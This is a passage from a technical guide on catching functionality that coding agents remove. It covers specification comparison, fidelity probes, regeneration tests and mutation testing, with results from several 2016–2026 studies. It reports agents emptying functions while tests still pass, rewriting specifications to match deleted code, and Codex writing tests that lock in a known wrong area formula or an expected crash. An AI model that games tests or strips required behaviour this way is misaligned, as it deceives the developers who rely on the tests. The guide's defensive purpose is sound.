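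Language models can drop requirements when they rewrite a specification. In an online-banking case study in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026), ChatGPT translated a specification for money transfers into Z, a formal notation based on set theory. The original required the source account to belong to the user named as the source. The Z version named a user and an account but didn't connect them, so it permitted a transfer from somebody else's account. Farchi's proof that transfers never change the total amount of money in the bank still held, because the total doesn't depend on who owns the accounts. Farchi found the omission only by reviewing the Z version.

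Farchi reports that once specifications grew past a few pages, ChatGPT sometimes "silently dropped tasks or sections", but doesn't say how often. The study's only author also judged the results, and the ChatGPT version, from early 2026, is unknown, so the study can't show how common the problem is in current models. Farchi recommends dividing long specifications into smaller parts. Counting the numbered items before and after a rewrite would be an easy additional check.

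A program may not follow its specification, even when the specification is complete. Farchi acknowledges that the proof applies to the specification and does not show that the generated code implements it.

### Comparing specifications recovered from code

To find lost functionality, a reviewer can write a specification for the old version and another for the new, working from the code. Each specification lists the inputs the version accepts, the results it returns, the errors it raises and its side effects, and is preferably written without looking at the other version. The reviewer then compares the two lists and investigates every item that appears in only one.

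In the refund program, the reviewer lists "adds the order number and amount to the audit log" for the old `write_audit` and nothing for the emptied function. The difference shows that R4 was lost, even if no document mentioned it. The reviewer has to work from what the code does, because the emptied function keeps its name and may still have a comment describing the log.

*MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of comparison for code translated between programming languages. It gives a language model a function and its translation. One component, the Specification Analyzer, extracts a contract for each function from its signature, type declarations and comments, or infers one from the code if there is no documentation. It then compares what the two functions are for, which inputs they accept, and which conditions hold before and after they run. If the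 original returns 1 for success and 0 for failure but the translation returns true or false, the analyzer should report a difference.

Another component compares results and side effects, so it should also detect a missing audit entry. Four more examine control flow, data flow, library calls and error handling. A coding agent then writes and runs tests to check the suspected differences, and a final model call gives a verdict on whether the two functions are equivalent.

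Ibrahimzada and colleagues tested MatchFixAgent on 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects. It reached a verdict on 99.2% of them, compared with 71.6% for existing tools, which mostly depend on the projects' own tests. Where both gave a verdict, they agreed on 72.8% of pairs. The researchers examined 145 of the disagreements by hand and found MatchFixAgent right in 60.7%. That share was 84.1% against a tool that translates Go into Rust, but only 12.5% on a set of more complex translations written by people.

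MatchFixAgent gave 57 wrong verdicts in those disputes. In 30 of them, the model relied on a hallucinated fact about the code, and in another 10 it missed an input that would have exposed a difference. Verdicts were more reliable when the tools agreed, but 4 of the 110 agreed verdicts that the researchers checked were also wrong.

Removing all six analyses together reduced the system's accuracy by 39.7%, which doesn't show how much the specification comparison contributed. The benchmark contained only functions that had a translation. If an agent deletes a function, there is nothing to compare it with, so someone has to match the list of original functions against the list of translated ones before using a tool like this.

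Comparing recovered specifications also treats the old code as correct. If the old refund program accepted 31-day-old orders by mistake, the recovered specification would contain a 31-day limit, and fixing the mistake would look like lost functionality. If an earlier agent had emptied `write_audit`, both specifications would lack the audit entry and the comparison would miss the loss. Someone who knows the business therefore has to review the recovered items before they become requirements.

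### Testing a specification with questions

A specification recovered from old code can protect only the behaviour it describes. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) presents a way to find what is missing or wrong in such a specification when developers use it to build and test a replacement for old business software.

A *fidelity probe* is a question about the program's behaviour, paired with a reference answer from the code. A language model writes both, either by reading the code directly or by starting from a fact extracted by conventional program analysis, such as what happens when a particular condition holds. In a separate call, a model answers the question from the specification alone and indicates whether the specification contained enough information. Another call compares the two answers. A disagreement is a *contradiction* if the specification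 supplied an answer and a *gap* if it didn't. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which the answers agree.

One probe for the refund program might be "What does the system record after paying a refund?" The old code records the order number and the amount after the fee. If the specification lacked R4, the result would be a gap, and a new requirement would be needed. A specification that required the log to contain the amount originally requested would need correcting, because that is a contradiction. The method limits questions to business behaviour, such as R4 and R5, that someone could observe through the program's outputs, stored data or interactions with other systems.

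A model then revises the specification to fix the gaps and contradictions. A high score on the questions that guided the revision might mean only that the model had patched those particular points, so Erata and colleagues scored the result on a fixed set of questions that the revising model was not given. Their main experiment used 911 of these held-out questions on 15 programs from CardDemo, Amazon's sample credit-card application.

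| Method | Fidelity on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Original specification | 0.587 |
| One revision guided by probes | 0.784 |
| Seven revisions from the source code, without probes | 0.817 |
| Seven revisions, with new probes each time | 0.885 |
| Seven revisions, with the same probes each time | 0.908 |

With new probes each time, the gaps fell from 256 to 59 and the contradictions from 120 to 46. Reusing the same probes gave the highest held-out score, but those specifications scored on average 3.7 percentage points higher on the reused questions than on the held-out ones. With new probes, the average difference was 0.1 points. So a team that measured progress only on reused questions would overestimate it.

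Revisions can also damage correct requirements. If *F* is the current fidelity, *p* is the share of failing questions that a revision repairs and *r* is the share of agreeing questions that it breaks, the next fidelity is *(1 − r)F + p(1 − F)*. Fidelity stops improving when it reaches *p/(p + r)*. On a core group of 13 programs, the first revision repaired 204 of 322 failures and broke 24 of 463 agreements. The seventh repaired 19 of 51 failures and broke 21 of 734 agreements, so fidelity fell slightly even though the revision broke under 3% of agreements.

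The scores depend on models that can make mistakes. An expert with access to AI-prepared assessments checked samples against the source code. The reference answers were right in 119 of 120 cases, but the verdicts were right in only 93 of 120 for the original specification and 109 of 120 for the final one. Five of 30 edits introduced a false claim. In a related run, the specification correctly said that users who left an administration menu went to the sign-on screen. The reference answer was wrong, so the model made the requirement wrong to match it, and the measured fidelity rose.

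The comparison is also lenient about detail. Its instructions allow a general statement that the program checks the limit to match an exact threshold, so a specification that omitted the 30 days from R2 could pass.

The same questions can show what is lost when someone condenses a document. For a proprietary system of about 480,000 lines, making the document one step more abstract reduced its fidelity from 0.857 to 0.426, mainly because the new version omitted behaviour that the earlier one had described. That is a much larger loss than the single ownership rule lost in Farchi's study, although some of the omitted detail may not have mattered.

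If an agent has already changed a program, the probes have to come from the old code. The emptied refund program would give "nothing" as the reference answer to the question about records. The method lets the revising model remove requirements that the code doesn't support, so the model could delete R4 from a correct specification. Erata and colleagues also haven't yet tested whether better specifications lead to better replacement software.

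### Rebuilding the program from its specification

Another way to test a specification is to have someone build the program from it. If the new version lacks a feature, the specification may have omitted it. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) applies this *regeneration test* to code that developers at a technology company produced in conversation with an AI agent. A language model reads the conversation and the resulting code change, then writes a specification of the intent, the important design decisions, the required behaviour and any facts that can't be learned from the rest of the code. A second agent starts from the code as it was before the change and tries to recreate the change from the specification alone.

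AfterVibe scores the result out of 6. Tests taken from the original session are worth up to 3 points. A model also derives specific behavioural checks from the conversation, the original code and the developer's summary, and these are worth up to 2. An overall judgement of whether the new code meets the original intent is worth 1. The checks don't come from the recovered specification, because they would then miss any behaviour it had left out.

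In one example, a cleanup tool had to distinguish a failed read from a failed deletion and to skip a customer's records only when two lists were both empty. The recovered specification included both rules, and the tool rebuilt from it scored 6. The developer's summary omitted both rules, and the tool built from that summary scored 0.5 because it treated the two kinds of failure as the same and stopped when either list was empty.

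The study covered 72 code changes, and 68 of them received a complete score. The recovered specifications averaged 5.06, compared with 4.23 for the developers' summaries. Only 54.4% of the rebuilt changes passed all three parts of the assessment. Rewriting the weaker specifications in response to failed checks, for up to three rounds, raised the average to 5.74. The researchers kept the best-scoring version for each task, so this average could not have fallen.

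A control experiment makes these scores less reassuring. Paltenghi and Chandra removed about half of each original change and graded what was left. The behavioural checks still passed for 47% of the tasks and the tests for 42%. The tests even passed for 51% of tasks when the code came from an unrelated task, because many of them checked little more than whether the program compiled. The behavioural checks passed for only 1.4% of tasks with unrelated code, so they were much better at detecting entirely wrong code than at detecting missing parts of the right code.

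The refund program has the same problem. If the recovered specification omits R4, the second agent will probably build a program without an audit log, and the four original tests will pass. The regeneration test reveals the omission only if some other check examines the log.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* recommends having two people or models implement a specification independently, because differences between their programs show where the specification is ambiguous. But an incomplete specification can lead both to write the same wrong program, and then the comparison will not reveal the gap. Paltenghi and Chandra found that when two attempts from the same specification both failed, their code was nearly as similar (0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1) as when both succeeded (0.89). They used the same model for every attempt, which may have made similar failures more likely.

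### Checking the code item by item

With the behaviour list fixed, the reviewer looks for each item in the new code. For R4, the reviewer starts at `refund`, follows the call to `write_audit` and looks for the statement that adds the entry. In the emptied program, the path ends at `pass`, so the item is missing. Starting from the function that users call also reveals features that exist in the code but are never reached, such as the unused library code that Ma and colleagues found. For each item that is present, the reviewer records the line that produces the effect and the assertion that checks it.

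This procedure catches the loss of R4 and R5 because both are on the list. It would miss the loss of the audit entry if the shop had started the log at its accountant's request and nobody had updated the specification. A list made from documents can leave out behaviour that appears only in the old code, and that behaviour has to be added before the procedure can protect it.

Language models can do the checking quickly, but they raise many false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judged correct code to be defective or to violate its requirements. Asking them to explain their decision and propose a correction made this worse. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) also found that models wrongly rejected code more often when given more complex prompts, though two alternative strategies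 improved the results.

These studies concern correct code that models rejected, so they don't establish how often models overlook missing behaviour. They show that a report of a missing feature needs confirmation before anyone changes the program. If the model had to identify the path it followed and the place where the behaviour stops, a reviewer would have something specific to check, though asking for detailed reasons may also increase false alarms.

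When an item really is missing, *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) lets the team either fix the code or revise the specification. But an agent free to choose could delete R4 from the specification to match the emptied function, and every later check against the revised specification would pass. The person who approves the revision should therefore see which items it removes.

### Specification drift

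Even a good list becomes less reliable if nobody maintains it. When people or agents change a specification or its program without updating the other, the two differ more and more. This is called *specification drift*, and it can happen even when all the tests pass.

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and studied 266 active, popular code repositories that contained specifications for AI agents. The practitioners said they compared specifications with code mainly when they completed a change, and less as an ongoing practice. The study also found that implementation details may help agents but make specifications prone to decay. This is a reason for a behaviour list to say "adds an audit entry" instead of "calls `write_audit`". The first stays true if someone renames the function, and becomes false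 if someone empties it.

In *The Spec Growth Engine*, Grabowski (2026) proposes an automatic check that compares specifications with the code before the team accepts a change. It blocks the change if, for example, some code belongs to no specification or uses another component without declaring it. It only warns about other mismatches, such as a declared dependency that no code uses or a required behaviour that has no test.

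The division makes the check stricter about undeclared additions than about removals. If an agent deleted the email from the refund program, the specification's now-unused dependency on the mail system would only produce a warning, as would the missing tests for R4 and R5. If the agent also deleted R4 from the specification, Grabowski's rules would require a person to approve the change, but only if the system classed it as breaking the component's public contract.

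Grabowski describes a design but does not measure how many losses it catches. A team that mainly wants to avoid losing functionality could make the two warnings block a change whenever they concern an item on its behaviour list. For the refund program, that rule would block even a harmless change until somebody wrote assertions for the audit entry and the email.

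## Checking whether the tests would notice a removal

*Mutation testing* automates the last step in making a behaviour list, removing each behaviour to see whether a test fails. A tool makes many altered copies of the program, called *mutants*, and runs the tests on each. If at least one test fails, the tests have *killed* the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant *survives*, so an agent could make the same change without failing a test.

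### Starting from the old version

Mutation testing can only alter code that exists, so a reviewer should run it on the program as it was before the agent's change. Any altered version that still passes the tests shows behaviour they leave unprotected. The reviewer writes tests for the unprotected behaviour that matters, confirms they pass on the old program, and then runs them on the agent's version. If the agent has already finished, the old code will usually still be in the project's version history.

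Running the tool only on the agent's version can be misleading, because removing features can improve the result. Suppose the agent has emptied `write_audit` and `email_customer`. Before that edit, a tool that empties one function at a time would find 2 of the refund program's 6 functions unprotected. Afterwards, it would skip those 2, because emptying an empty function changes nothing, and it would find no problem with the other 4.

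A later run can still show whether the tests depend on a library's code. Ma and colleagues checked this with a no-op ablation, which emptied parts of a delivered library. This can expose new code that the tests never use, but it can't detect a feature the agent has already deleted.

### Extreme mutation step by step

*Extreme mutation* removes everything a function does in one change. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) introduced it in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* for Java programs, where functions are called methods. Their tool first adds logging to the program and runs every test once to record which methods each test reaches. It excludes any test that already fails. Then it replaces the body of one method at a time and reruns the tests that reach that method.

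The tool selects only methods that at least one test runs, so the reviewer also needs an ordinary coverage report to find the methods that no test runs. It also skips methods with no statements, one-line methods that just read or set a stored value, constructors (which set up new objects), and compiler-generated code.

If a method returns nothing, which Java calls *void*, the tool deletes all its statements. If it returns a value, the tool replaces them with a single line that returns a constant. It makes two mutants with different constants, such as 0 and 1 for a whole number or false and true for a yes-or-no value, in case one happens to be the right answer.

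A function is *pseudo-tested* if the tests run it but none fails on any of its mutants. If even one test fails on one mutant, the function is *required*. The table shows the procedure applied to the refund program and its four original tests.

| Function | Replacement body | Tests that fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | Return 0, then 1 | All three that contain an assertion | Required |
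| `check_age` | Do nothing | The 45-day-old order | Required |
| `cap` | Return 0, then 1 | Both that expect 90 | Required |
| `deduct_fee` | Return 0, then 1 | Both that expect 90 | Required |
| `write_audit` | Do nothing | None | Pseudo-tested |
| `email_customer` | Do nothing | None | Pseudo-tested |

Anyone could make these edits by hand in a program this small. For larger Python programs, Bekele (2025) built *PyPseudo*, which adapts the Java methods to a language where functions don't have to declare the type of value they return.

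A pseudo-tested function definitely has a gap in its tests, but a function can be classed as required and still be poorly protected. For example, `deduct_fee` counts as required because the tool tried only the return values 0 and 1, even though the stub that always returns 90 would pass all four tests.

### How common pseudo-tested functions are

Niedermayr and colleagues give an example of how a function can be pseudo-tested even when a test contains an assertion. A class keeps a running total that starts at 0. The test adds 6 and asserts that the total is even. It runs every line and branch of the class, but it still passes if someone empties the `add` method, because the total stays at 0, which is also even.

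Niedermayr and colleagues then analysed 14 open-source Java projects. In the six with unit tests, which check small pieces of code, an average of 11.4% of the tested methods were pseudo-tested. The average was 35.5% in the other eight, where they used system tests, which run the whole program. The figures for those eight ranged from 6.4% to 71.4%. A system test runs many methods but may check only the final output. They concluded that method coverage was an acceptable guide to the effectiveness of unit tests but not of system tests. The browser tests in Ma and colleagues' study operated a finished component from outside, so high coverage from tests like those is probably weak evidence of their effectiveness too.

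Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with a different tool in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*. They examined 28,808 methods in 21 Java projects, 19 of which were not in the earlier study, and found that 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. Projects with lower coverage tended to have a larger share (a correlation of −0.67), though some well-covered projects also had methods whose results no test checked.

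Several of these gaps were in tests that looked reasonable. In Apache Commons IO, a library for reading and writing data, one class sends the same data to two destinations. The test checked that both destinations received the same content. If the `write` method did nothing, both would be empty and the test would still pass. In another project, a test called a method that should raise an error and ignored the error, but the test would also pass if no error occurred.

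### Which gaps developers want to fix

Finding a pseudo-tested function does not show that developers need a better test for it. Vera-Pérez and colleagues sent improved tests to four projects, and the developers accepted all of them. When the researchers described a problem to three other teams without supplying a fix, one team changed its tests, one opened a general issue and one did nothing. Developers agreed that the findings were relevant but often prioritized new features and existing bugs.

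The researchers also reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects. The developers thought only 30 were worth more testing. These included core functions, functions that outside programs use, and checks that reject invalid input. The developers were less concerned about generated code, debugging messages and short methods that only pass a request to another method. Some methods fit both groups, so deciding whether to test them further required knowledge of the project.

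Betka and Wagner (2021) studied commercial software from the semiconductor industry in *Extreme mutation testing in practice*. The software had 11,424 unit tests, but 291 of 2,041 methods (14%) were pseudo-tested. When they counted the lines in those methods as uncovered, line coverage fell from 89% to 82%.

They examined 25 of the methods in detail. Eight were pseudo-tested because the tests had no assertions, such as a test that opened and closed network connections without checking that any connection existed. Three had tests with good assertions that missed one property, such as a table's header. The tests ran the other 14 incidentally, and these methods typically wrote logs or stored data that no test examined.

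Betka and Wagner suggest that it would probably be enough to fix the missing and incomplete assertions and mark the incidental methods in the coverage report. That may suit ordinary logs, but `write_audit` would also count as incidental, and the shop requires an audit log. Niedermayr and colleagues rated methods' importance by their names and put monitoring methods such as `logInfo` in a low category. A reviewer who sorted survivors by type could dismiss the one that matters most. Checking each survivor against the behaviour list avoids this, because R4 is on the list whatever its function is called.

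### Small changes and the 30-day boundary

Traditional mutation testing, which is older than extreme mutation, makes one small change within a function. Each kind of change is a *mutation operator*. Common operators reverse a condition, change a comparison or return value, replace multiplication with division, or delete a statement. The table shows seven mutants of the refund program.

| Change | Test that fails |
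|---|---|
| Refuse at `>= 30` instead of `> 30` days | None |
| Refuse at `<= 30` instead of `> 30` days | The 5-day-old order |
| Divide by 0.9 instead of multiplying | The 5-day-old order |
| Return `amount + 1` instead of `amount` | The 5-day-old order |
| Delete the call to `check_age` | The 45-day-old order |
| Delete the call to `write_audit` | None |
| Delete the call to `email_customer` | None |

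The mutant in the top row changes "more than 30 days" to "30 days or more", so it refuses an order that is exactly 30 days old. The original program accepts that order, as the behaviour list requires. None of the four tests uses such an order, so the mutant survives. Extreme mutation misses this gap because it only shows whether the tests would detect the loss of the whole age check. A test would kill the mutant if it requested a refund of 100 on a 30-day-old order for 100 and expected 90.

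A real example of the same limitation comes from Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry (2018), who built *Descartes*, an extreme-mutation add-on for the Java testing tool PIT. In one method, the tests detected every extreme mutant but missed a change to the smallest number the method was supposed to handle.

A method can also get a perfect result from small-change mutation even though no test would fail if its body were deleted. In the 2018 study of pseudo-tested methods, PIT made 69 small changes to a method called `load` in jsoup, a library for web pages. Every change crashed the program, so the tests killed all 69 mutants. But deleting the method's entire body caused no crash and failed no test, so an agent could have removed it unnoticed.

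### Deleting one statement at a time

Extreme mutation can also miss a removal when one function does several jobs. Suppose the refund program had no `write_audit` helper and the line that adds the audit entry was in `refund`. Emptying `refund` would make three tests fail, so the function would count as required, even though deleting only the audit line would still make no test fail.

*Statement deletion* finds such gaps by removing one statement or block at a time. In *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024) compared it with extreme mutation on 27 Java projects. They found 722 pseudo-tested statements, about 1.4% of those the tests ran. Of these, 350 (48%) were in methods that extreme mutation had classed as required.

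PIT's default small-change operators would have missed some of these. The projects contained 1,997 statements that raise an error, but PIT produced only 82 mutants in them. Losing such a statement matters when it enforces a rule, as `raise RefundError` does for the 30-day limit. In one text-encoding method, 23 of the 63 statements were pseudo-tested, but PIT made three mutants in the whole method.

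Maton and colleagues examined 119 of the 350 statements by hand. They excluded 27 because the code was uninteresting, the deletion had no effect on behaviour, or the tool had made a mistake. For 70 of the remaining 92, a test ran the statement but no assertion checked its result, so a developer could catch the deletion by adding an assertion. In the other 22, the assertion checked only part of the output, no test targeted the statement, or a test that expected one error also accepted errors from elsewhere.

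### Equivalent mutants and the mutation score

Some mutants survive because the change makes no difference to what the program does. These are *equivalent mutants*, and no correct test can kill them. For example, someone might rewrite the cap like this:

```python
def cap(order, requested):
    if requested > order.paid:
        return order.paid
    return requested
```

Changing `>` to `>=` here affects only requests for exactly the sum paid. Both lines return the same sum in that case, so the mutant is equivalent. The same change to the age check is not equivalent, because the changed code refuses a 30-day-old order that the original accepts. A reviewer can tell the two apart only by working out what the code does. No algorithm can do this for every program, although tools can recognise many simple cases.

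The *mutation score* is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) gives the standard formula, which amounts to:

*mutation score = killed / (total − equivalent)*

Suppose a tool makes 20 mutants, 2 of them are equivalent, and the tests kill 14. The score is 14 / (20 − 2), or 78%, and the other 4 survivors are real gaps in the tests. If the reviewer didn't exclude the equivalent mutants, the score would be 14 / 20, or 70%. If the reviewer assumed that every survivor was equivalent, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had to in their study of coverage, it would be 14 / (20 − 6), or 100%.

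Deleting code can raise this score, just as it can raise coverage. If an agent removes the code that contained the 4 real survivors and no other mutants, the score becomes 14 / (16 − 2), or 100%, but the program no longer does whatever that code did. A team that gives an agent a target score should therefore calculate the score on the old program and allow the agent to change only the tests.

The mutation score also depends on which operators the tool uses. In an example from *MMT* (2024), which presents a mutation tool for Java, the tests scored 83% with the predefined operators. The same tests scored 69% after an operator that deletes certain methods was added, because they did not detect the loss of a method that formats messages. The percentage is therefore useful for comparing runs with the same operators, but the list of surviving mutants is more useful for finding unprotected behaviour.

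### Selecting mutants at Google

Even a medium-sized program can produce thousands of surviving mutants, so large companies try to show developers only the useful ones. Maton and colleagues describe how Google concentrates on *productive* mutants, those most likely to lead developers to improve their tests. Google found that statement deletion is one of the most productive operators, and its developers also use block deletion to find code that may be redundant.

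Google also doesn't mutate code it considers uninteresting, such as logging. This reduces pointless reports, but a team that copies the rule should make an exception for any log on its behaviour list. Otherwise the tool could treat the shop's audit log as routine logging and never check whether the tests would notice its removal.

Another way to narrow the search is to take the functions that the agent altered or deleted and mutate them in the old version. The list should also include any function that lost a caller. If the agent deletes the call to `write_audit` from `refund`, the audit log stops working even though `write_audit` itself is unchanged.

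### Language-model mutants at Meta

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, Meta's system for using language models to create mutants that target a particular concern. It starts with a description of something that could go wrong, such as an earlier privacy bug. A language model reads a class (a unit of code that groups related functions) and its existing tests, then writes a mutant of the class that contains a similar bug. The system keeps the mutant only if it compiles and passes the existing tests. If the model judges that the mutant behaves differently from the original, it writes new tests, and the system keeps those that pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

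Between October and December 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes from products including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, using Llama 3.1 70B. Of 31,677 mutants, 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests, and the model classified 4,660 of those as behaving differently from the original code. ACH produced 571 new tests, of which 277 did not increase line coverage. A tool that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded nearly half.

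Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%). They judged only 36% of the scored tests to be definitely or possibly related to privacy, but they often accepted the others for covering an awkward case or untested code. The acceptance rate was 56% at WhatsApp and 90% at Messenger, a difference Foster and colleagues attribute to team culture.

The model was less reliable at recognising equivalent mutants. In a sample of 381 mutants that the researchers checked by hand, it found only 47% of the equivalent ones, and 79% of its claims of equivalence were right. Many of the mutants it misjudged only added a comment describing a bug that the code did not have. When the system removed added comments and discarded identical code before asking the model, these figures rose to 96% and 95%. The engineers reviewed tests, not mutants, so missed equivalents wasted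 computing time but not the engineers' attention.

A reviewer could use the same approach to check items on a behaviour list that standard operators seldom reach. For the refund program, one item is that a refused refund adds no audit entry. A model could write a mutant that adds the entry before checking the order's age. All four original tests would pass, because none reads the log. As with other forms of mutation, the reviewer has to do this before the agent's change. ACH treats the current code as correct, so if the audit log were already missing, its tests would pass without it.

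Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) says ACH's tests are guaranteed to catch the mutants. This guarantee holds because ACH runs each test on the mutant before keeping it. The guarantee does not cover the real bugs that the mutants imitate.

Other researchers have tested a similar method on short programs. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that MUTGEN, which gives a model feedback about surviving mutants, reached scores of 89.5% and 89.1% on two sets of Java programming exercises. MUTGEN did better than an established test generator and a model without the feedback. Those exercises are much simpler than a commercial application, so the scores don't predict how well MUTGEN would do on one. Mutants can also help grade the tests an agent writes and strengthen benchmarks for coding agents.

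Meta later began generating tests for specific changes under review. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes *hardening* tests, which protect working code against future faults, from *catching* tests, which expose a fault in a new change. ACH produces hardening tests and discards any that fail on the code under review, because a failing test can't be added to the suite. But *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) explains that some of the discarded tests pass on the code as it was before the change, so they may have exposed a fault in the change. A test that passes on the old refund program and fails on the agent's version would be good evidence that something was missing from the new version.

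A difference between two versions may be what the developer intended, so a person still has to compare it with the specification to decide whether the loss was a mistake. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta evaluated its newer system on more than 22,000 generated tests. In one subset, the system identified 41 issues, and Meta confirmed 8 as real defects.

### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

A mutation score is informative only if tests that detect artificial faults also tend to detect real ones, and researchers disagree about how far they do. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues summarise several experiments that support this link. The experiments depend on two assumptions: that programmers' mistakes are usually small, and that tests which detect simple faults will also detect complicated ones. Other researchers have questioned when these assumptions hold. Maton and colleagues cite work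 by Just and colleagues, who identified statement deletion as similar to a real fault but concluded that it needed a stronger mutation operator than the usual ones.

Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues found that small-change mutants were much more likely to survive in pseudo-tested methods than in required ones. In the image library SCIFIO, the tests killed 1% of the mutants in pseudo-tested methods and 84% in required ones. This shows that the two kinds of mutation point to similar weaknesses, but not that either predicts real faults, because it compares one set of artificial faults with another.

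The dispute does not affect every conclusion about removed functionality. A mutant with an empty `write_audit` contains the same edit the agent made. If that mutant survives, the agent's version will also pass those tests, even if mutants are a poor guide to other kinds of fault. Each surviving deletion is therefore direct evidence of a specific gap in the tests.

A high score is harder to interpret, because a score of 90% does not mean that the tests would detect 90% of what an agent might remove. The agent might make a change that the tool never tried, such as returning 90 from `deduct_fee` or making `write_audit` ignore database errors. Neither is a standard mutation, and both can pass tests that kill most mutants. The studies of pseudo-tested code also planted their own changes in ordinary Java projects and did not measure removals by coding agents.

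### The cost in computing and review time

In principle, every mutant requires another run of all the tests. Betka and Wagner's 11,424 tests took 12 seconds, so running them all on each of 2,706 extreme mutants would have taken about nine hours. The tool finished in 13 minutes because it ran individual tests only 597,877 times instead of about 31 million. Most of the reduction comes from skipping tests that never reach the changed function. The table compares this run with small-change mutation on the same software.

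| Method | Mutants | Survivors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme mutation | 2,706 | 409 | 13 minutes |
| Small changes, 7 default operators | 7,989 | 2,176 | 37 minutes |
| Small changes, 66 operators | 79,350 | 23,835 | 4 hours 1 minute |

The difference can be much larger on other programs. Descartes was faster than PIT's default small-change engine on all 21 projects in its evaluation. On Apache Commons Lang, a collection of general Java utilities, Descartes took about 2 minutes and the default engine about 21. On Spoon, a tool for analysing Java code, Descartes took nearly two and a half hours and the default engine almost 57 hours.

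The time people spend on the results is often the greater burden. Betka and Wagner calculated that if each problem took five minutes to fix, the 291 pseudo-tested methods would take about 24 hours. At the same rate, the 2,176 survivors from the default small-change operators would take about 181 hours. The five minutes is an assumption, but the difference is a good reason to start with extreme mutation. Deciding which findings matter can be quicker, since the lead developers in the 2018 study discussed 101 methods in 3 hours and 21 minutes, or about two minutes each.

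Timing also affects whether anyone acts on the results. Betka and Wagner interviewed two developers, who said they would be most likely to fix a pseudo-tested method while writing tests, and probably wouldn't if they learned about it during code review or from a separate quality team. Two developers are too few to generalize from, but their answers support mutating the program before giving a coding agent its task, so that the team can add the missing tests while somebody is already working on tests.

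A practical approach is to run extreme mutation on the whole program, then use statement deletion and small changes on the functions that the agent is likely to touch or that implement behaviours on the list. For the refund program, extreme mutation would show that the tests don't protect the audit log or the email, and small changes would show the same for the 30-day boundary.

### What to do with a survivor

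If a survivor breaks required behaviour, the remedy is an assertion that fails on it. The refund program needs one for the audit entry and another for the email. Here, the mock of the mail system stores each message in a list called `sent`:

```python
def test_refund_adds_audit_entry():
    audit_log.clear()
    refund(recent_order, 100)
    assert audit_log == [(recent_order.id, 90)]

def test_refund_sends_email():
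    mailer.sent.clear()
    refund(recent_order, 100)
    assert mailer.sent == [(recent_order.email, 90)]
```

If `recent_order` is an order for 100, both tests pass on the original program. The audit test fails if someone empties `write_audit`, and the email test fails if someone empties `email_customer`. Because the tests compare exact contents, they also detect a duplicate entry or an email that gives the sum before the fee.

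An assertion's position matters as well as its content. In Amazon's Java toolkit for its cloud services, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues found an assertion inside a mock, where it ran only if the program called the mock. When they emptied the method that calls the mock, the assertion never ran and the test passed. The refund tests avoid this by checking the list after `refund` has finished. Rerunning the mutant after adding a test checks that the new assertion works.

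If the surviving change removes code that nobody needs, deleting the code may be better than testing it. But a surviving change doesn't prove that the code is unneeded, because the tests still pass whether the change removes a dead function or an untested audit log. Someone has to check that no other part of the system uses the code and that no item on the behaviour list depends on it. An agent told only to eliminate surviving changes might skip that check, since deleting the code also eliminates them.

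Other surviving mutants are harmless and can stay. The changed code may behave the same as the original, or the change may affect only a debugging message that the team does not want to test. The team can keep a short record of the mutant, why it was accepted and who decided, so that the next reviewer does not repeat the work. The reason should describe the behaviour, as in "a request for exactly the sum paid returns the same amount either way", so that a later reviewer can tell whether it still holds after the code changes.

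## When the agent writes the tests

The agent that wrote or changed the code often also writes the assertions that a mutation run shows to be missing. It can draft a test, run it, see what the program does and adjust the test until it passes. This is quick, but the expected results may then come from the code that the tests are supposed to check.

### Where the expected result comes from

Testers call the source of a test's expected result its *oracle*. If the oracle is the specification, the test passes only when the program does what the specification requires for that input. But if the author runs the program and records what it did as the expected result, any program that behaves the same way twice will pass, even if that behavior is wrong.

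Copying a program's current output into a test as the expected output makes sense while the program is correct, because the test will detect later changes. But if a feature has gone missing, the expected output will be the output without that feature. Anyone who restores the feature will then get a failing test, and an agent told to make the tests pass might remove the feature again.

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry library. OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that the library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². It then wrote a test that required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, although the correct area is 4π. Codex had to produce a passing test suite without changing the library, so it could not correct the formula, but it could have left the assertion out.

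In another library, a check should have rejected a call with missing inputs. When Codex tested such a call, it got past the check and the program crashed on a subtraction. Codex changed its test to expect the crash. Pasternak and colleagues studied 675 Codex runs on 225 projects and found faulty expectations of this general kind in the final tests of 75 runs (11%).

### Four tests for the audit entry

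Suppose an agent has emptied `write_audit` in the refund program, and the shop then asks it to test the audit log. It could write any of these:

```python
# Only runs the code
def test_audit_runs():
    refund(recent_order, 100)

# Mocks the audit log and checks nothing
def test_audit_with_mock():
    with patch("refunds.audit_log"):
        refund(recent_order, 100)

# Copies the current output
def test_audit_copied():
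    audit_log.clear()
    refund(recent_order, 100)
    assert audit_log == []
```

All three are *vacuous tests*, which pass even when the behaviour they are supposed to check is missing. The test that just runs the code would fail only if `refund` crashed.

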